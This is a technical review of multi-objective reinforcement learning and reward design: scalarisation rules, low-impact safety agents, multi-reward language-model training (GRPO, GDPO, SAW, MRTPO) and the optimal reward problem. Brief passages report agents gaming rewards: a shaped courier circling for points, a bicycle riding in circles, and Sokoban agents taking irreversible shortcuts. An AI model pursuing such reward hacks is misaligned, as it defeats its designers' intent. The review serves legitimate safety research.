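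Lexicographic rules rank the rewards by priority, and the strict version uses the second reward only to break ties on the first. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give algorithms for this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and prove that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. Exact ties are uncommon, though, so the second reward may have little effect. If care comes first, the courier always takes route B and scores 0 for speed.

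Thresholded lexicographic ordering counts the first reward only up to a set level, after which the agent maximises the second. With a threshold of 3 for care, the agent chooses route C. This is closer to what designers tend to want from a safety requirement, but someone has to choose the level, and the agent gets no credit for being safer than required. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods they discuss were heuristics without guarantees, and that the agents could fail to reach the goal. They propose fixes and their own policy-optimisation method.

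Soft maximin replaces the threshold with a curve. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas proposed several such functions, of which the most successful has the unwieldy name "split-function exp-log loss aversion". It transforms each objective's value x separately and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The function gives each additional unit of gain less weight and each additional unit of loss more. It converts a gain of 3 to about 1.4 and a loss of 3 to about −19. An agent using this function will usually prioritise whichever objective is doing worst, but it never ignores the others entirely.

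The soft-maximin score depends on the units in a way that a weighted sum does not. Measuring both of the courier's rewards in units ten times as large, so that 10 becomes 1 and 6 becomes 0.6, makes the function nearly straight over the range that matters, and the choice moves from C to A:

| Rule | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 3 | 3 | A |
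| Chebyshev, relative shortfall (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | C |
| Care first, strictly | care 0 | care 6 | care 3 | B |
| Care of at least 3, then speed | fails | speed 0 | speed 3 | C |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 3 | C |
| Soft maximin | 2.40 | 1.95 | 2.77 | C |
| Soft maximin, units ten times as large | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.52 | A |

### Agents that avoid side effects

Safety researchers have compared thresholds and curves on low-impact agents, which have one reward for doing a task and another for leaving the rest of the world alone. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues built such agents for *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). Their impact reward is potential-based, meaning that each state is scored by how disturbed it is, and the agent is rewarded or penalised for the change in score from one state to the next. For example,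 an agent that opens a door loses a point and gets it back by closing the door. They combined this reward with the task reward in several non-linear ways, including a thresholded rule that gives the impact reward priority until it reaches a set level.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, used this thresholded rule as their baseline and took over its four test tasks, all in small grid worlds:

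- In Breakable Bottles, the agent carries two bottles along a corridor. If it holds both at once it may drop one, with a 10% chance at each tile along the way, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick a dropped bottle up again.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, and pushing it aside takes longer.
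- In Doors, the agent can walk round by a corridor in ten moves, go through doors and leave them open in six, or close them behind it in eight.

The agents received a task reward and an impact reward. The researchers judged them by a third score that the agents never saw, which was the task reward minus a penalty for damage left at the end, such as 50 points for each bottle on the floor. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every condition 100 times. The average scores were:

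| Task | Soft maximin, in training | Threshold, in training | Weighted sum, in training | Soft maximin, after | Threshold, after | Weighted sum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 27.4 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 | 10.8 | −15.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 | −4.0 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 |

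Soft maximin did better than the threshold during training on three tasks, most clearly on Breakable Bottles, where the thresholded agent sometimes stalled. Early in training it made many random moves, so every way of finishing the task looked too risky, and below the threshold it was mostly indifferent to the task reward. It recovered only as it explored less. Smith and colleagues also rounded the inputs to their function to make the curve more like a series of steps, and the agents generally did worse as the steps grew. This supports their explanation that a smooth function helps because the agent can always learn from small changes in either reward.

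According to their abstract, soft maximin reached the same optimal performance as the threshold after training. This is true of three tasks but not of Sokoban, where soft maximin averaged 4.36, compared with 40 for the threshold. An average of 4.36 would result if 19 of the 100 trained agents moved the box aside and the other 81 pushed it into the corner. This is a serious failure for a safety method, because the agent can never undo a push into the corner.

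Rescaling the rewards showed how much the Sokoban result depended on units. When the researchers made the impact reward ten times larger, soft maximin scored 40. They had predicted that a smooth function would cope better than a threshold with such changes, and they concede that it did not. Rescaling the task reward by anything from a hundredth to a hundred barely affected the threshold, because it uses the task reward only to rank the actions that are safe enough. But when they reduced the impact reward to a tenth of its size, the final scores under the threshold fell to 25 in Doors and −4 in Sokoban. Both the threshold and the smooth function therefore depend on an assumption about how large a harm is.

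A further experiment compared the exp-log function with an older one, MORE. MORE uses −exp(−x), which levels off, so an agent hardly responds to gains once nothing is going badly. The agents were tested in a world with food, drink and gold, where gold did not run down but fetching it used up some food and drink. Both agents kept themselves supplied. When gold was at its most valuable, the MORE agent spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps on it, while the exp-log agent spent about 258 and had slightly less food and drink. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the designer minds the agent having less of these. In the version with only food and drink, an agent using a weighted sum settled on one and neglected the other.

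### The case for several objectives in alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that vector rewards suit this work because people hold several values, change their minds about how to trade them off, and disagree with one another. It describes an agent by Harland and colleagues that learns a set of policies and watches how a person reacts to its actions. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of what the person wants, and switches to a policy that fits.

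If the objectives stand for different people's interests, u becomes a rule for fairness. The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest ones the most weight. The Nash welfare function multiplies the utilities and takes the d-th root, so measuring one person's utility in larger units does not change which policy is best. The *Practical Guide* warns against treating one person's objectives as separate agents that vote or bargain. A bargain between speed and care may not be the trade-off the user wants, and can even leave both lower than necessary.

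Smith and colleagues also argue from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They suggest that an agent will optimise any one faulty measure less strongly if no single objective can dominate, but say they did not test this. The approach should help most when the measures fail in different ways. If the courier's speed and care scores both came from the same faulty sensor, keeping them separate would not protect against that sensor's errors.

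Vamplew considers a multi-objective approach essential if a general AI built by reinforcement learning is to have any chance of being aligned with people's interests. The experiments do not support such a strong claim. Many use small tasks, and most work in the field considers only two to four objectives, whereas one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values. There is also little data in which varied groups of people rate the same behaviour on several scales.

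Some recent work deals with steps that earlier researchers left to the designer. *LEMUR* (2026) combines multi-objective reinforcement learning with feedback about people's preferences, and *Objective-Behavior Alignment* proposes diagnostics for choosing among the policies that training produces. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains a language model to follow a preference vector that sets how much helpfulness and harmlessness should count. Researchers are also more interested in comparing the rules for combining objectives, as in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025). *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) examines which ways of resolving conflicts between objectives the environment will favour if people or markets repeatedly copy some agents and discard others. A standard algorithm can still miss the best plan for a two-leg journey,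 which suggests that the methods have not become more reliable as quickly as their uses have expanded.

### Whether the specification problem returns

One can object that multi-objective methods only replace one hard design problem with another. A designer who could not write a single reward that captured what she wanted now has to write several, plus a rule for combining them. A mistake in that rule can do as much damage as a mistake in the reward.

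The soft-maximin experiments support this. In an earlier version of the work, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) include a scaling factor for each objective and leave all of them at 1. They suggest that a person might set the factors, or that the agent might learn them. The Sokoban results show how much can depend on that choice. Another of their functions squares the impact value and makes it negative, on the assumption that the value is never above zero. It did worse than the thresholded rule on three of the four tasks. The researchers then noticed that the environments reported changes in impact, which can be positive. The function turns positive values into penalties, so it could count repairing damage against the agent. Even specialists working on toy problems had made a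 specification error in the part meant to make the agent safe.

Still, a designer who chooses from a set of trained policies can see what each one achieves and need not write down u. Tuning weights requires guessing how each change will affect behaviour. For example, a power company that wants to double its output cannot simply double the weight on output, because results do not change in proportion to weights. The *Practical Guide* describes two studies of a wet clutch, a part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found better policies.

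Separate values also make mistakes easier to find. In another of the guide's examples, a household robot smashes a vase and is asked why it did not swerve. An agent with one reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. An agent with several could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave too much weight to avoiding the dog.

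These benefits depend on having a person available to compare the policies and few enough policies to compare. A reservoir's managers gain a great deal because they can meet to compare a handful of plans. If an agent must act by itself for months under one fixed u, its designer has a wider choice of rules, including ones that can reach route C, but must still get the rule right in advance, much as with a single reward.

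Changing u also cannot make up for an objective that the designers left out. The guide imagines an agent that controls traffic in part of a city and treats pollution as a single objective. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school, where it ought to be low. No weight on total pollution can express a concern about where the pollution occurs, so the designers have to replace that objective with two, pollution across the whole area and pollution in sensitive places, and learn a new set of policies.

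## Combining several rewards in language-model training

Developers who train language models on several rewards mostly add the rewards up, often with equal weights, because their usual algorithms expect one number per answer. When a language model is the agent, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete.

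A training run on mathematics problems might give one point for a correct final answer, one for the required format and one for staying under a length limit. Simple programs can check all three. For qualities such as safety or tone, developers use a reward model, or have another language model mark the answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call training on checkable rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", to distinguish it from training on human judgements. With either kind of training, the developer can also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

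### From scores to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is now the usual algorithm for verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and the program adds up the rewards of each answer j to get a total r_j. It then compares that total with the rest of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A_j is the answer's advantage. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average instead. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so a reward's variance matters as well as its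 accuracy.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards information when the total has several parts. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn a point for correctness and a point for format:

| Rewards of the two answers | Totals | GRPO advantages | Advantages if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
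| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the second row the better answer succeeds on both counts, but GRPO reinforces it no more strongly than the half-successful answer in the first row. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose the remedy in the last column. GDPO applies the formula to each reward separately and adds the results. It then rescales all the advantages in the batch of questions, so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards. (Liu and colleagues give 0.71 and 1.41 where the table has 1 and 2, because they use the sample standard deviation.)

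GDPO cannot distinguish the two answers in the third row, one of which is correct and the other well formatted. Each answer gets an advantage of +1 for one reward and −1 for the other, and these cancel when added. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have the same sum for every answer. Liu and colleagues mention such a case, in which three answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and say that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages, but this is true only of each reward separately.

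Separate normalisation also changes how much a point of each reward counts. Suppose the courier chooses only between route A (speed 10, care 0) and route B (speed 0, care 6). GRPO ranks A higher because its total is 10 and B's is 6. With equal weights, GDPO ranks the routes equally because normalising each reward separately removes the rewards' original scales. This is useful if the designer chose the units arbitrarily, but if she meant a point of speed to be worth the same as a point of care, it discards that trade-off.

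### What GDPO gains in experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format in 80.7% and 76.3% of cases, respectively. For a model twice the size, GDPO improved on GRPO by 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format.

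Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO separates the first two rows of the table, but the small model trained this way never learned the format and scored 0% on it. This is evidence that the number of distinct advantages GDPO preserves does not fully explain its results. Part of the gain may come from putting the rewards on one scale, since the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward.

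For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult school competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
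| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Training shortened answers but made every model less accurate on AIME, though the loss was smaller with GDPO than with GRPO. Across five benchmarks and three models, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in 10, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, so the accuracy results don't fully support the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO.

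### Weights that fail to steer

Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. In the run with the smallest model, both algorithms reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. To counter this, Liu and colleagues gave length less weight when training the 7B model. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

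Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's initial 55.4%, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit. Lowering the weight on this conditional reward then lengthened the answers steadily, as expected. The condition amounts to applying a non-linear utility function to each answer's rewards. A short wrong answer now scores nothing, whereas the plain sum scored it as highly as a long correct one.

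Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, a study from July 2026, tested weights on a task with three rewards. Their models turned a written description of a business process into a diagram in a standard notation. One reward measured whether the diagram followed the notation's rules (syntactic quality), one whether it was simple enough to read (pragmatic quality), and one how closely it matched a reference diagram (semantic quality). An invalid diagram usually scored −1. They trained each model with equal weights and then with three times as much weight on one reward as on each of the others. Starting from models already fine-tuned on example diagrams, the reward that received the extra weight changed as follows:

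| Model | Reward given more weight | Score with equal weights | Score with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Syntactic | 0.926 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pragmatic | 0.934 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic | 0.594 | 0.564 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Syntactic | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Pragmatic | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Semantic | 0.567 | 0.548 |

On Llama, giving any quality dimension extra weight lowered its score. Emphasising semantic quality also left only 38 valid diagrams out of 105, compared with 102 under equal weights. On Qwen, extra weight on pragmatic quality raised it by a small but statistically significant amount, while syntactic quality fell from 0.888 to 0.812. The abstract's statement that emphasising a dimension fails to improve it is therefore too strong for Qwen.

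That conclusion may also be too strong for Llama, because training runs varied so much. Rombach and colleagues ran two mathematically identical implementations of the equal-weight reward. Starting from the fine-tuned Llama, the two scored 0.869 and 0.926 for syntactic quality. Starting from a Llama without fine-tuning on diagrams, they scored 0.839 and 0.664, and produced 39 and 88 valid diagrams. Extra weight on syntax gave 0.769 from that second starting point, which is between the two equal-weight scores. The study gives developers good reason not to rely on weights to control training, but showing that extra weight is harmful would require repeated training runs.

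### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights do not adjust to how much the model has already learned. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-calling run in which the correctness reward levelled off around step 25 to 30, and only then did the format reward start to rise rapidly. Once nearly all answers earn about the same reward, most of the remaining differences are noise. GDPO magnifies that noise because it divides by the standard deviation, which is then small. In one of the paper's examples, differences of 0.05 on a reward the model has already learned become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from the reward it is still learning.

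SAW, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, sets each reward's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation in the current batch, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a share p of answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the coefficient is

$$CV = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This is 3 when 10% of the answers succeed, 1 when 50% do, and 1/3 when 90% do. The calculation needs no extra passes through the model and added less than 3% to training time, whereas a method that compares the gradients of the rewards added at least 159%.

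The gains were modest. On tool calling, SAW raised the accuracy of the 1.5B model from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, which a language model scored out of 20 for quality and conciseness, SAW raised the total from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. The same language model supplied the training rewards, so some of this improvement may be specific to that judge. He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time. They also point out that adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation but not which answers are better.

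Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure progress more directly. They define a reward's saturation s as the batch average's position between the lowest and highest possible values, from 0 to 1. They normalise each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then replace its weight w with

$$\tilde{w} = w\,(1-s)^{\gamma}$$

The weights stay fixed at γ = 0, and a larger γ shifts more weight to rewards with room to improve. This shift can change whether training makes an answer more or less likely. For example, a well-formatted wrong answer might have an advantage of +2 for format and −1 for correctness, when format is 90% saturated and correctness is 50% saturated. With fixed equal weights, its total advantage is +1, so training makes the answer more likely. With γ = 0.75, the total is 2 × 0.1^0.75 − 0.5^0.75, or about −0.24, so training makes it less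 likely.

Their most informative comparison trained a 7B model several times with each method and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

Saturation-aware weights beat SAW by only 2.5 points with answers of the same length, and results varied between repeated runs with standard deviations of about 2. Both methods produced more accurate but longer answers than GDPO, so some of the gain came from favouring accuracy over brevity. The improvement over the original model is small, but the answers are less than half as long.

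The saturation formula assumes that the model can reach the highest possible reward. If a faulty checker rejects a fifth of all good answers, the average can never rise above 0.8, and that reward keeps part of its weight however well the model does. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the nominal room for improvement can differ from the real room, and they found their method sensitive to corrupted rewards. A more extreme way to change the weights is to use a single reward model for each batch, chosen by a bandit algorithm, which learns from trial and error which option gives the best results.

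### Crediting the tokens that earned each reward

All these methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a database query is correct except that it uses "at least 30" where the question asked for "more than 30", they penalise the whole query. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, which applies each reward only to the tokens it concerns.

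Each reward's checker relies on some information, such as the required format, an error message or a reference query. MRTPO runs the finished answer through the model twice, with the information for all the rewards in the prompt and then with one reward's information removed. If the model's prediction at some token changes a lot, that token is probably relevant to the missing reward. The program measures the change q and multiplies the reward's advantage at that token by

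$$(1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q}{\bar{q}}$$

where q̄ is the average change over the answer. With β = 0.5, as in the main experiments, a token of twice the average relevance gets 1.5 times the advantage and an irrelevant one gets half. The multipliers average 1, so each answer keeps the same total credit.

For writing database queries, MRTPO averaged 68.6% accuracy with a 3B model and 73.2% with a 7B model, compared with 67.3% and 71.6% for GDPO. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the multipliers among an answer's tokens, so it depends on which tokens get the credit. On instructions with five to thirteen separate constraints, MRTPO gained 2.4 and 3.2 points on a benchmark whose constraints the models had not seen in training. For tool calling, with only two rewards, it mainly sped up learning. After ten steps, the 1.5B model used the right format in 97% of cases, compared with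 2% with GDPO, but final accuracy was similar. The extra passes made each step 10 to 20% longer, and the method cannot help with rewards such as length, which cannot be credited to particular tokens.

The same experiments include an independent test of SAW, in which adding it to GDPO lowered the 3B model's average from 67.3% to 65.9% but raised the 7B model's from 71.6% to 72.2%. The small gains that He et al. found on other tasks may therefore not carry over.

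### One model per reward, combined afterwards

A developer can also postpone the trade-off until after training. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Alexandre Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on different rewards and then averaged the copies' parameters. With two rewards, the merged model has the parameters

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

and the user can change λ, and with it the balance between the rewards, without any more training. Averaging parameters is different from averaging behaviour, however. Nothing guarantees that a network halfway between two good ones will be good, though it often is when both started from the same pretrained model.

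Conditioning avoids this problem by training a single model on many weightings and giving it the current weighting as part of its input. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* does this with a preference vector for helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the model has to learn a whole range of behaviours.

Zhai and colleagues describe rewarded soups as early work, and recent research on GRPO has concentrated on training with all the rewards together. That research has not shown merging to be worse, because the experiments on GDPO, SAW, saturation-aware weights and MRTPO compare joint-training methods only with one another. Wang, Chen and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 that revive merging, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* and *SMOPD*. *SMOPD* trains specialists and merges them by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the others.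 Merging and conditioning are most useful where users want different balances, as with helpfulness and caution, but users don't need to adjust the balance between correctness and formatting.

### Whether changing weights change the objective

If one model can achieve the maximum on every reward, that model is optimal under any positive weights. Changing the weights then affects only how quickly training reaches that model. Rewarding tool calls for both correctness and format is close to this case.

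When rewards conflict, saturation-aware weights can also change the policy that training converges to. Suppose again that the courier chooses between routes A and B, and takes A on a share p of its trips. Training on a fixed weighted sum leads it to take A every time or B every time, unless the two routes tie. Under saturation-aware weights with w equal for both rewards, speed has saturation p and care has saturation 1 − p. The advantages favour A when p is below a half and B when p is above a half, so the courier settles on taking each route half the time, with an average speed of 5 and an average care of 3.

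The changing weights follow from a fixed criterion of a different shape. Setting aside the division by standard deviations, weights proportional to 1 − s are the slopes of

$$u = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k\,(1-s_k)^2$$

Training with γ = 1 therefore performs gradient ascent on a function that penalises the squared shortfall of each average reward from its maximum. This function is a scalarised expected return that uses a curved utility function instead of a weighted sum. SAW combined with GDPO approximately performs gradient ascent on the sum of the logarithms of the average rewards, which ranks policies as the Nash welfare function does. A developer who adopts either method has chosen a new trade-off, perhaps unintentionally. He and colleagues allow separate, fixed priority weights that multiply SAW's, but these only adjust the trade-off that SAW's formula sets. MRTPO comes closer to changing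 only the path that training takes, because it redistributes credit within an answer without changing each reward's total.

The experiments are consistent with this analysis but cannot confirm it. When Wang, Chen and colleagues raised γ from 0.75 to 1, average correctness rose from 0.533 to 0.540 and the average length reward fell from 0.923 to 0.899, as one would expect if γ sets the trade-off. But they trained for only one pass through the data, and if γ changed only the course of training and not its final result, the two runs would still differ when stopped early. To rule this out, researchers would have to train until the rewards stopped changing, then hold the reward weights fixed and check whether further training changed the model.

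## Rewards designed or learned to suit the learner

A designer can treat the reward as a part of the agent, like its learning rate, and choose whichever reward leads that agent to do best by her own standard. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program. A reward for winning is hard to learn from because it comes only once a game. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen comes sooner and may produce a program that wins more often, even though taking queens is not the designer's goal.

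### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a search problem. It starts with an agent A, including its learning algorithm and settings, a set of reward functions that A could use, and a probability distribution P over the environments that A might face. When A spends a lifetime in environment E learning from reward r, it produces a history h, and a fitness function F scores that history. The optimal reward function is

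$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here 𝓡_A is the set of available rewards and ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the distribution of histories that A produces in E when it learns from r. The formula contains one search inside another. During its lifetime, the agent searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward in its environment, while the designer searches across lifetimes for the reward that gives agents the highest average fitness. F covers the whole lifetime, including the early part when the agent still acts poorly, so a reward that speeds up learning can be the best choice even if every agent would eventually reach the same policy.

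Singh and colleagues require the set of candidate rewards to include a fitness-based one, which rewards the agent only for what raises its fitness. By definition, the optimal reward therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one, but it takes experiments to find out how much better it does, if at all.

### An agent that plays with boxes

The main experiment uses a 6 by 6 grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Two of the four corners hold a box each, so there are six possible environments. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat then because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step; otherwise it is hungry.

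The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward for each action in each state. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed, but not on where the agent was. They did this under two conditions. In one, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food at all during the first half. The best reward functions were:

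| Situation | Food throughout | Food in the second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

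The best fitness-based rewards had only two values, 0.7 and −0.005 in the first condition and 0.5 and −0.01 in the second. In both conditions, agents with these rewards ate less, averaged over 200 environments, than agents with the rewards in the table.

The winning reward functions reward the agent for opening a box even if it gets no food. When food arrives only in the second half, a half-open box raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01 for one step. That small difference is enough for the agent to spend the first 10,000 steps going to the boxes and opening them, so it has already learned to do this when food appears. An agent with the fitness-based reward has no reason to prefer one action to another before then.

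The reward for opening boxes also leads to a better routine. An open box takes 10 steps to close on average, which is usually longer than the walk between the boxes, so in most of the environments an agent eats more by going back and forth between them. Agents with the winning reward learned to do this, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

The comparison is fairer than it might look, because the best fitness-based rewards also encourage exploration. The agent's table of estimates starts close to zero. If the agent gets a small negative reward for each step it is hungry, each action it tries turns out worse than its initial estimate, so it moves on to untried actions. A fitness-based reward that gave 0 for hunger could not have this effect and did much worse.

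But the researchers had made it likely that playing with boxes would lead to more eating. They chose the closing probability so that running between the boxes would work better than waiting, and they let the reward depend on the state of the boxes. The experiment therefore shows that selection for eating can produce a reward for something else, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in environments that weren't designed to encourage it.

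The extra reward also has to be the right size. Some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat. Singh and colleagues had found a similar effect in their earlier experiment with food and water, where fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty and fell when the penalty was larger or smaller.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

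A second experiment by Singh and colleagues shows more clearly why the extra rewards help. A worm lies at the end of one of three dead-end corridors, and the agent cannot see it from a distance. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent learns a model of the environment and plans with it, but the model treats what the agent currently sees as the complete state of the environment. The model therefore has no record of which corridors the agent has just checked, and it predicts worms where the agent found them before.

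With a reward only for eating, this agent averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because it kept going back to places where its model wrongly predicted food. An agent that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward function also paid the agent for doing things it had not done recently:

$$r = 0.147\,\phi_{\text{eat}} + 0.989\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here φ_eat is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. This agent averaged 408.7 worms. Its model was still wrong about where the worms were, but the reward for novelty made it search all the corridors in turn.

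Sorg attributes the benefit of designed rewards to limits like this one on an agent's time, memory, model or planning. He calls agents with such limits bounded. In a longer version of the worm experiment, he added an agent that kept track of which corridors could still contain the worm. It ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful agent with the best reward and 0.006 for random movement. The reward therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

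Sorg also varied the size of a limit by letting the agent see the worm but restricting how far ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. At depth 0, the reward for novelty made no difference, because an agent that does not plan ignores it and acts at random. It also made no difference at depth 8 or more, because the agent never needs to look more than 8 steps ahead to find the worm in this environment, so it already acted optimally with the designer's own reward. At depths in between, the reward for novelty helped a lot, and in some cases an agent with it did at least as well as an agent without it that planned two steps further ahead.

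A designer would gain nothing by giving an agent with no limits a reward other than her own, because her own reward would already lead it to behave in the way that gives her the highest expected return. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument about people by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. In that argument, a creature that fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting descendants, but evolution favours a direct desire for food and sex in a creature that understands less.

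The best reward for a bounded agent can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg built a world with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm past several barriers without eating it. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn this. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly encouraged eating worms and punished eating fish, because an agent that learned to fish would have too little time left to benefit. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward did the opposite. Agents with the designer's preferences did not do better by fishing until their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

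A reward that compensates for a weakness can hurt an agent's performance once the weakness is gone. If an agent that already knew how to fish were given the reward that penalises eating fish, it would live on worms and do far worse than it could. Engineers who improve an agent's planning or memory therefore have reason to search again for a suitable reward.

Some rewards in Sorg's thesis depend more on the agent's weakness than on its environment. One agent could not tell apart two locations in a dark room and kept walking in and out of the same side. Sorg gave it a penalty for visiting places where its predictions had recently been wrong, plus a small reward for actions it had seldom tried. Its average rose from 0.014 worms per step to 0.090, close to the best possible for an agent that stays out of the room. A reward with nearly the same weights also worked in a second world, where a strong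 wind disrupted the agent's predictions in one location.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers who add rewards to speed up learning usually want the agent to end up with the same policy that the original reward would produce. Suppose the courier earns a reward only on delivery, and its designer adds a point for each block it travels towards the address. The courier can then collect points forever by going in circles, because it gains points when it moves towards the address and loses none when it moves away. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles until its designers also punished it for riding in the wrong direction.

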